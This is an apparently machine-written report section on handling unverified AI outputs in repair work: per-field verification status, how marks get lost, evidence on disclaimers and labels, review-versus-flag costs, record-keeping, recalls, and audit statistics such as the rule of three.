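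> **Unverified** output claims that an engine valve rocker arm can be made of aluminium. This concerns the type of part, not the part on any particular vehicle. You may use the claim as one candidate when searching for the material, but not to choose a welding method, cleaning chemical or replacement part. RoBERTa, further trained on a repair manual, version 2026-11, produced the claim without consulting any sources. The manufacturer, part number, alloy, coatings and inserts are still unchecked. The parts data editor is responsible for this entry, which expires on 5 March 2027 or when the model changes.

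The catalogue would store the same information in a form that other software can read:

```json
{
  "id": "MAT-004417",
  "component": "engine valves rocker arm",
  "property": "material",
  "value": "aluminium",
  "status": "unverified",
  "scope": "component_type",
  "permitted_use": ["candidate_search"],
  "prohibited_use": ["welding", "cleaning", "ordering"],
  "model": "roberta-base-repair-manual",
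  "model_version": "2026-11",
  "sources_consulted": [],
  "unchecked": ["manufacturer", "part_number", "alloy",
                "coatings", "inserts"],
  "responsible": "parts_data_editor",
  "expires": "2027-03-05",
  "expires_if": ["model_version_changes"]
}
```

The value and its status are in the same record, so a program that requests the material can get both. The "scope" line matters most if an expert later approves the entry. Someone who confirms from a manufacturer's drawing that one part number is aluminium has verified a narrower claim. The catalogue should save that claim as a new entry instead of marking this one "verified".

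A confidence score can sit beside the mark, but it shouldn't determine the status.

S1000D already has a way to enforce the scope. *S1000D Issue 4.0.1 Tagging and Authoring Guidelines* (Junod, Moore and Deuell, 2014), written for the US Navy, illustrates it with two fictional bicycles. An author can tag a step so that it applies only to serial numbers 1B070643 to 1B070699, and only after somebody has fitted a chain guard. The viewing software can then hide the step from a mechanic working on any other bicycle. A repair assistant could hide a limited approval in the same way.

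### How marks get lost

The simplest way to lose a mark is to copy only part of a page. A mechanic might photograph a torque table and leave out the banner at the top. The defence company L3Harris prints a warning in the footer of its forms, including its *Objective Quality Evidence Attributes List* (2024): "Printed or electronic copies are uncontrolled, validate prior to use". The warning stays with a copy of the whole page but is lost when someone pastes three lines into an email. Writing "aluminium (unverified)" in the table cell is clumsier, but that mark is much harder to lose.

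A reader who follows a link can also miss a mark. Junod and colleagues forbid links from one procedure into the middle of another, because a reader who arrives there may miss the warnings at the beginning. Automatic checks reject such links between steps. A mark at the top of a long AI-written procedure has the same weakness, so each dangerous step needs its own mark.

Summaries tend to drop qualifications. "Possible cause, unverified: worn seal" can easily become "The seal is worn." *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. The models often generalised findings too broadly, even when the prompt asked for accuracy, and their summaries were nearly five times as likely to do so as human-written ones. The study didn't cover maintenance, but a shift report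 that a model condenses from 30 work orders carries the same risk.

Translation can also make status labels inconsistent or wrong. A German translator, human or machine, might render "unverified" as "ungeprüft" on one page and "nicht verifiziert" on the next, so a search for either term would miss the other. Worse, "approved for limited use" might become "approved". If the software stores the status as a code and has one fixed phrase for it in each language, the translator doesn't have to translate the label.

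Exporting data can remove marks from thousands of records at once. Suppose the repair assistant stores a part number and a status, but the work-order system has a field only for the part number. The export will run without an error, and verified and unverified part numbers will look the same. UK BIM Framework's *Guidance Part C* (2020) gives an example from building projects in which descriptive data has to transfer between two systems along with the documents.

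Under S1000D, a manual can either keep its warnings in a shared store that its modules refer to or copy them into each module. Aerospace and Defence Industries Association of Europe's *How to use the specification* (2016) requires anyone who sends modules that refer to the store to send the store with them. Copying takes more space but is safer for verification marks, since a small garage may not have software that can follow the references.

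Finally, unverified outputs can become training data. If a model's guess about a failed bearing enters the maintenance archive without a mark, the next model may learn from it and make the same guess. A reviewer who checks the new output against the archive will find that they agree. Malyi and colleagues kept the original codes alongside the new ones, with a link to each source work order, so a later team could separate the technicians' entries from the model's. A site that trains or tests models on its own records should do the same, and exclude unverified values from anything it uses as an answer key.

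### Storing the status and blocking the order

These losses all happen because the mark and the value are in different places. The main remedy is to store a status with each data field rather than with the page or the work order. Esri's *Updating the verification status for records (Aeronautical Solution)* describes something close to this in mapping software for aviation data. When a technician verifies a record, the software fills in who verified it, the date and the result.

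"Unverified" should also be the default. The software should treat a blank, unreadable or unfamiliar status as unverified, and reset the status whenever anybody edits the value. A combined value should take the lowest status of its parts. If a model's unverified estimate of bolt length goes into a torque calculation, the torque is unverified even if the formula is right. That rule would make almost every forecast unverified, so it is better to give counts with a forecast, such as "based on 400 failure codes, of which 120 are unverified".

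The last countermeasure is a work-order system that blocks an order while any value in it still needs approval. Suppose a pump order contains an expert-approved part number, an unverified manual page reference and an unverified torque for the coupling bolts. The software could allow the page reference if it is marked as unverified, because the mechanic will open the page anyway. It should block the order until the torque is approved, and show which field caused the block and who can approve the value.

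Publishing software already has gates like this. In PTC's program, the "Complete Task" button stays disabled until the author corrects any validation errors in a module. Unlike a status check, which depends on someone having looked at the value, these checks cover the module's structure and the project's writing rules, so a correctly formatted torque value in the wrong unit would pass.

If any user can change "unverified" to "verified", people in a hurry will try to release orders by changing the mark without checking the values. Only an authorised person should be able to change it, one value at a time, giving a page number or a measurement for each.

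### General warnings and AI labels

Chatbot answers often carry a notice that they may contain mistakes. The notice is true and easy to add, but it doesn't show which answers are wrong.

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) tested a disclaimer and two other measures. Their 400 participants answered logic questions from a law school admission test or estimated quantities from pictures, first alone and then again after seeing a model's advice. The measures reduced reliance on wrong advice but generally failed to improve *appropriate* reliance, which means following good advice as well as rejecting bad advice. In a workshop, mechanics would tighten fewer bolts to the wrong torque but would also ignore more correct answers.

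This matches the older flight-simulator experiment in which adding the word "Verify" to an aid's instructions made no difference. A general warning is a request for more care, but it doesn't make checking any easier.

Evidence on labels that show a text's origin is mixed. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. Some were told that AI wrote it, some were told that a human expert wrote it, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it, yet the labels had no significant effect on how far people changed their views or how accurate they found the message.

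Altay and Gilardi (2024) did find an effect with 4,976 people in the US and Britain. Labeling news headlines as AI-generated made them seem less accurate, even when they were true or written by people. Labeling a headline as false had about three times the effect. Neither study involved repairs, but in both, the label failed to help people tell correct information from incorrect information, which is what a mechanic would want from it.

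Sites also shouldn't rely on the model to write its own warnings. Sharma and colleagues (2025) found medical disclaimers in 26.3% of models' answers to health questions in 2022, but in under 1% by 2025. Such warnings can disappear without anyone deciding to remove them. If the site's own software adds the mark, it will still be there after the next model update.

### Expressed doubt and highlighted words

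Expressing doubt about a specific answer works better. Sunnie Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions, most of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers included first-person doubt, as in the title, participants agreed with it less and got more questions right. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant. Doubt made people accept fewer wrong answers, but they still accepted some.

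Having a model say "I'm not sure" conflicts slightly with the Federal Aviation Administration's advice to treat AI as a tool and not talk about it as a person. A site could get some of the benefit of that wording by being specific instead: "The manual lists two torques for this bolt, and the answer uses the one for engines before 2018." No study has compared the two wordings, but the specific one gives the mechanic something to look up.

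Marking answers as uncertain helps only if the marked answers are the ones more likely to be wrong. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of models' answers when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Wording that matched the model's internal confidence brought people's estimates closer to the model's actual accuracy. However, a wrong answer would still be worded confidently if the model's internal confidence in it was high.

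Highlighting is even more precise, because it can mark a single number in a paragraph. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) tested highlighting on people comparing cars with an AI search tool. Users relied too much on the tool when it was wrong. Colour-coding the answers by the model's confidence made users substantially more likely to spot wrong information, and their decisions improved.

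How much highlighting helps depends on what it marks. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) gave 30 programmers AI-written code in three forms. One had no highlighting, one highlighted the words the model had given the lowest probability, and one highlighted the words a separate model predicted a programmer would change. Highlighting the least probable words was no better than no highlighting. Programmers finished faster and made more focused edits when the words they were predicted to change were highlighted.

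The study is small, but its result makes sense because a model can assign similar probabilities to "fit" and "install", where the choice doesn't matter, and a high probability to "110 lb-ft", where a mistake would matter. A repair assistant should therefore highlight torques, part numbers, isolation steps and anything that doesn't match the manual, whatever probability the model assigns to the words.

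### When unmarked outputs look checked

Marking only some outputs can make the rest more dangerous. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) named this the implied truth effect. In one of their experiments, 1,568 people decided which news headlines they would consider sharing. The table shows how often they chose false headlines.

| Labels in use | False headlines with a warning | False headlines without one |
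|---|---|---|
| None | – | 29.8% |
| Warnings on some false headlines | 16.1% | 36.2% |
| Warnings on some false headlines and "true" labels on some true ones | 13.7% | 26.9% |

Warnings worked on the headlines that had them, but people became more willing to share the false headlines that had none. Adding "true" labels removed this increase, presumably because people no longer assumed that a headline without a label had passed a check.

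When an expert flags only errors, readers can't tell whether an unflagged output was verified or never examined. Suppose a model produces 100 outputs, 20 of them wrong, and an expert has time to examine 30. The expert finds six errors and flags them. Of the 94 outputs without a flag, 24 are verified and right, but nobody has examined the other 70, which include 14 errors. If every output is marked verified, rejected or unverified, a mechanic can trust the 24 and check the 70.

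If 70 of 100 outputs carry an "unverified" mark and every mark is a red banner, mechanics will probably stop noticing them. A better design gives verified values a positive mark with a page number, shows "unverified" in plain text beside the others, and keeps strong warnings for the few cases where somebody could get hurt. Very dangerous values need safeguards that don't depend on a warning.

### When a flag is enough

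The "or" in the 2023 rule lets a flag replace expert approval. That makes sense only if the person using the output can check it, has a reason to, and can recover from a mistake.

The earlier cost formula can be extended to show the trade-off. As before, p is the chance that an output is right, E the cost of an error, R the cost of an expert's review and d the share of errors that a check catches. Let h be the share of users who heed the flag and check, c the cost of each of those checks, and n the number of times people use the output. If users catch errors as well as the expert does, a flag costs

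n × [h × c + (1 − p) × (1 − h × d) × E]

and a single expert approval costs

R + n × (1 − p) × (1 − d) × E

Suppose an output has a 95% chance of being right, an error costs 1,000 and an expert review costs 50. Half of the users heed the flag, each of their checks costs 20, and a check by either a user or the expert catches 70% of errors. For a single use, the expected cost is 42.5 with the flag and 65 with approval. For two uses, it is 85 with the flag and 80 with approval. Approval becomes cheaper because the expert reviews the output only once.

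If an error costs 50,000, approval is cheaper even for a single use, at 800 against 1,635. The result also depends heavily on h. If only one user in ten heeds the flag in the first example, flagging costs 48.5, barely less than the 50 the site would lose with no mark. A site can estimate h from how often people open the linked manual page before they use a flagged value.

A flag is therefore reasonable for a list of candidate materials, a suggested manual page or a first guess at the cause of a fault, when a trained mechanic will take a measurement anyway. It is much less suitable for customers and apprentices, who may understand the flag but have no way to check the answer.

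The software should withhold a dangerous output until it has approval. Greying out a torque value or hiding it behind an "I understand" button isn't enough, because a mechanic who has read "149" may remember it. The assistant can still show the rest of the procedure, with a blank where the torque belongs and a link to the right page of the manual. The software should also withhold any unapproved output that would go straight to an agent or another program, because a banner has no effect on, for example, ordering software that reads only the part-number field.

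The strongest argument against withholding an unverified number is that people will look for one elsewhere. A mechanic who finds a blank may ask a free chatbot, which will give a number with no mark. That is a good reason to show the manual page in place of the number, so that the approved source is also the quickest one.

In rare cases, waiting for verification is dangerous. If a ship loses its steering in a storm and the crew can't reach the manufacturer, an unverified repair procedure may be better than none. The captain or chief engineer should decide whether to use it. The procedure should stay visibly marked as unverified, and the crew should treat the repair as temporary until someone qualified has inspected it.

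## Records, audits and withdrawal after approval

If a wheel bolt snaps a year after a garage tightened it, the model may have given the wrong torque, the manual may have been wrong, the reviewer may have misread it, or the mechanic may have ignored a correct instruction. To find out which happened, an investigator needs a record of what the reviewer saw and decided. The table shows such a record, with invented details, for the earlier example of a torque in the wrong unit.

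| Item | Example | What an investigator can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Output as shown | "Tighten the wheel bolts to 110 lb-ft" | Whether the model made the mistake |
| Model version and full input | Repair assistant 4.2, the mechanic's question, the car's details and the manual pages that the software supplied | Whether the question described the right car |
| Source and revision | Manufacturer's manual, revision 12, page 214 | Whether the reviewer used the current manual |
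| Changes | "lb-ft" became "N·m" | Whether the reviewer introduced an error |
| Reviewer | Name, authorisation, date and time | Whether the reviewer had authority that day |
| Decision and reason | Approved with changes, because page 214 gives 110 N·m | What the reviewer checked |
| Scope | Wheel bolts on this model, 2019 to 2022 | Whether the mechanic used the output on the right car |
| Jobs | Work orders 5521 and 5534 | Which other cars may have the same fault |

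The garage has to save the output because asking the model again may produce a different answer, as the US Department of the Interior's generative AI policy (2026) points out. The product's name doesn't identify the model version, since a vendor can change the model behind it overnight.

### Why a chat history isn't enough

The US transport department (DOT) doesn't let its staff rely on a chatbot's history as a record. Under its 2026 AI policy, software deletes prompts and outputs automatically after seven days. AI tools "are not approved recordkeeping repositories" under the policy, so staff must move anything that counts as a record into a designated system. The department classifies a record by its business purpose, whether or not AI produced it. By that logic, a torque approval is a maintenance record, and a garage should keep it for as long as its other maintenance records.

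Seven days would be far too short for repair work. The Dallas crash happened the year after the hail claim that led to the glued roof, and the trial came four years after the crash.

For federal agencies, the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* explains that AI text can become a record when staff rely on it for a decision, circulate it or save it in the agency's own system. Text that stays on a platform such as ChatGPT isn't necessarily a record. In one of the memo's examples, an agency may require staff who use AI to search for documents under freedom-of-information law to keep their prompts in the case file, as evidence of how they searched. A mechanic could similarly keep the prompt with the work order.

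A workshop should keep the model's drafts, even though the memo lets agencies destroy an "intermediary" record once they have used it to create a later one. If the garage deleted the model's draft after correcting it, nobody could tell that the model had given the wrong unit.

Even a permanent chat history would be an incomplete record. It may contain three different answers without showing which one the mechanic used. It also doesn't show which manual page the reviewer opened or whether the reviewer approved anything.

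### What cancels an approval

| Event | What loses its approval | What would restore it |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer revises the manual | Every output that relies on the changed pages | A comparison with the new revision |
| The site changes the model or the prompt | Any permission to skip review, and any text that the software generates again | A new sample of checked outputs |
| Somebody modifies or replaces the equipment | Use of the output on that machine | A check against the new configuration |
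| An accident or near miss occurs | The output involved and others like it, until the investigation ends | The investigator's findings |
| The site finds that a reviewer lacked authority | Everything the reviewer approved without it | Review by an authorised person |

A procedure that an expert compared with the manual line by line can stay in use after a model change if nobody has altered either since, because a new model doesn't make an old text wrong. The change does matter for outputs that the site released on the basis of the old model's good record.

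The person who approved an output may never hear that the equipment has since changed. *Alert Lifecycle and Best Practices for Predictive Maintenance Alert Lifecycle Management*, by the Boeing engineers Sindewald, Latini and Rice, describes a valve on the 737 MAX that helps to control the temperature of air taken from the engines. A seal in the valve tended to tear, so Boeing wrote software alerts to predict the failure. The supplier then modified the valve, which made the alerts obsolete on modified aircraft. Boeing is suppressing them for airlines that have reported the modification, and this has taken many years. A site can shorten such delays by having its software withdraw the affected outputs when a mechanic closes the work order for a modification.

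### Finding every affected job

When a site withdraws an output, its software should first block new uses and hold any open work orders that contain it. The software can then list the closed jobs that used the output, if it saved the output's reference number in each work order at the time. Searching for the value instead works poorly, because a search for "110" will bring up hundreds of unrelated jobs and miss any job where the mechanic converted the figure to 149 N·m.

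Suppose a site withdraws a torque value for pump coupling bolts after using it on 40 jobs. Five of the pumps are still in the workshop, 32 are running and three have new owners. The site should deal with the running pumps in order of the harm a failure could do, and stop the most dangerous ones at once. Its mechanics will probably have to replace the bolts, because they can't tell with a wrench whether an overtightened bolt has stretched. The recall stays open until somebody has recorded a result for each of the 40 pumps, including attempts to trace the three with new owners.

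The site should also look for related outputs, starting with those that share the model version, prompt or manual page. If the reviewer misread the page, the search should include that reviewer's other approvals. The site should search printed work cards and saved templates separately, and recalculate any forecasts that used the withdrawn value.

A withdrawn output should stay in the database with the reason for its withdrawal. Sindewald and colleagues recommend documenting why an alert became obsolete so that later teams don't recreate it. A model could easily produce the same wrong torque value again, and if the record is kept, software can compare new answers with withdrawn ones.

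### Auditing released outputs

A recall starts after somebody notices an error. To look for errors that nobody has noticed, a site can have a second expert check a random sample of released outputs from each consequence class against the approved source. The second expert shouldn't see the first decision or who made it. Mixing in some rejected outputs helps, because the expert then can't assume that a colleague approved every output.

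When the two experts disagree, a third person should settle the question by checking the manual or taking a measurement. A disagreement doesn't prove an error, as the 2023 materials study showed.

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, and reviewers stop 40 wrong ones and release the other 960. An auditor checks 240 of the released outputs and finds three errors, or 1.25%. That suggests about 12 errors among all 960, so the reviewers caught roughly 40 of 52, or 77%. The 77% estimates how well the reviewers catch errors, but a mechanic using a released output needs the 1.25%, which estimates the chance that the output is wrong.

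Both estimates are rough because they depend on three errors. The 95% confidence interval is about 3 to 35 missed errors, which means the reviewers caught between 53% and 93% of errors. The auditor will also overlook some errors, so the true number of missed errors is probably higher than the estimate. Planting a few errors in the audit sample would show how much higher.

### What a clean audit proves

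An audit that finds no errors doesn't show that there are none. If a share q of outputs is wrong, the chance that n independent checks all come out clean is

(1 − q)^n

The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − q)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When q is small, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so

q ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table gives the exact bounds, which are close to 3/n except in very small samples.

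| Clean checks | The error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A company that claims fewer than one error in 1,000 therefore needs about 3,000 checks without an error. If it finds one error among them, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, or one in 630, and the checks no longer support the claim. The checks also have to be independent, so checking one torque value copied into 3,000 work orders counts as a single check.

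If a small workshop checks 60 outputs and finds no errors, an error rate of 10% is very unlikely, because at that rate a clean run of 60 would happen only about once in 550 tries. But at a rate of 2%, it would happen about 30% of the time, so the workshop can't say that 99% of its outputs are right, still less that they are safe enough for brakes. If it releases 500 outputs a year, up to about 25 could be wrong without contradicting the audit.

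It could pool its results with those of other workshops that use the same tool, as long as they repair similar machines.

### Counting false alarms as well

A reviewer who rejects every output will never miss an error, so a low missed-error rate doesn't prove that the review is good. Airlines face a similar problem when they judge software that predicts failures from sensor data, because software that never raises an alarm has no false alarms. *Aura* (2026) describes a system that monitored Boeing 777s and Airbus A320s at China Southern Airlines for over two months. It raised no false alarms in 13,000 flights and flagged one failure that maintenance records confirmed. By the rule of three, its false-alarm rate is below about one in 4,300 flights, though flights by the same aircraft aren't fully independent. These results don't show how many failures the system missed.

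Catching more failures usually means more false alarms. Wang, Wang and Osipychev, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Airplane Components Failure Prognostics Full Cycle Automation*, compared Boeing's existing alerts for air cycle machines, which cool cabin air, with two programs that learned by trial and error when to send an alert. They used a simulation they had built from real airline records. The last column of the table assumes one correct alert for each failure caught.

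| Method | Failures caught | Alerts that were right | False alerts per 100 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing alerts | 25% | 35% | 46 |
| First program | 44% | 23% | 147 |
| Second program | 61% | 18% | 278 |

In the records, airlines inspected the machine after about 73% of alerts. At that rate, the second program would cause nearly five extra wasted inspections for each extra failure it caught. Those inspections would be worthwhile under the researchers' scoring, in which catching a failure instead of missing it was worth nearly seven wasted inspections. But this assumes that airlines would keep inspecting as often when more than 80% of alerts were false. Sindewald and colleagues warn that leaving obsolete alerts in service can tire operators and make them distrust other alerts.

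Newer methods haven't removed the problem. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Pneuma*, tested fault detectors on records of 71,451 airline flights, covering nine combinations of aircraft type and fault in systems that supply compressed air. They set an easy target, requiring a detector to flag only 10% of the flights leading up to a fault, because too many false alarms would make inspections unaffordable. Even so, an average of only 23% of alarms from the best detector trained only on normal flights were correct, compared with 60% for the best detector trained on confirmed faults. Both figures would be lower in a fleet where faults were rarer than in the test.

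The gap between 23% and 60% is also a reason to keep audit results, because outputs that experts have confirmed as right or wrong can help improve the software that selects outputs for review.

In expert review, a false alarm is a correct output that the reviewer rejects. The auditor can count these by checking the rejected outputs in the sample. If 12 of 30 turn out to be right, needless rejections are wasting mechanics' time, and the mechanics may start asking a free chatbot instead.

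### Warning signs between audits

An approval rate near 100% may be reasonable if the model is nearly always right, but it is suspicious if audits show that the model makes more errors than the reviewer reports.

The software can record whether the reviewer opened the source and how long the review took. A review of a torque value that took eight seconds is strong evidence that the reviewer didn't check it, because nobody can open a manual, find the page and compare the value that quickly. Long times prove little, since people leave pages open while they do something else.

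A rise in corrections at one site could be due to a new type of machine, out-of-date manuals, a stricter reviewer or chance. A rise from three corrections per 100 outputs one month to nine per 100 the next is weak evidence of a change. If the site had 400 outputs each month and corrections rose from 12 to 36, the same rise in rate would mean that something had almost certainly changed.

Boeing's engineers also track how often airlines reject alerts or let them expire. They examine alerts with high rates more closely, but a high rate doesn't prove that an alert is faulty, because missing data or a parts shortage can have the same effect. A repair business could similarly track approved outputs that mechanics never use. Because a manager under pressure can explain away almost any number, the business should decide in advance what level of each of these signs will trigger an investigation.

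### Changing the level of review

According to the PHM Society's *Predictive Maintenance In Aviation Panel* (2023), United Airlines required each predictive alert to meet set criteria before entry, deployment and archiving. A committee could vote to pass, halt or revisit an alert, and the people who would use it could reject it. A repair business could use a smaller version of this process, in which a technician and a manager must both agree before a class of outputs moves to lighter review.

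They should base the decision on the model's original outputs, not the released ones. If a reviewer corrected five of 60 outputs before release, the model was wrong 8% of the time. A clean audit of the released outputs would show that the review worked, but it wouldn't justify ending the review.

With the review cost and catch rate used earlier, outputs whose errors cost 1,000 can skip review when fewer than about 7% are wrong. Sixty original outputs without an error would meet that test, because the upper bound on their error rate is 4.9%. Measuring an error rate close to the threshold would take 300. Even a small workshop could therefore check enough part numbers to stop sending every one to an expert. High-class outputs still need full review.

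Random checks after the change may take a week or two to reveal a problem. Suppose a site releases 100 part numbers a week without review and an expert checks ten of them. If the error rate jumps from 1% to 10%, the sample has a 65% chance of containing an error in the first week and an 88% chance within two weeks. Meanwhile, about nine wrong part numbers a week would reach the workshop.

The audit can raise false alarms too. Even at the old rate of 1%, about one weekly sample in ten will contain an error, so after a single minor mistake it makes sense to check another 30 outputs before bringing back full review. Full review should return the same day after an error that could have hurt someone, or after a change of model, prompt or equipment. Any reviewer should be able to order it without waiting for a vote.
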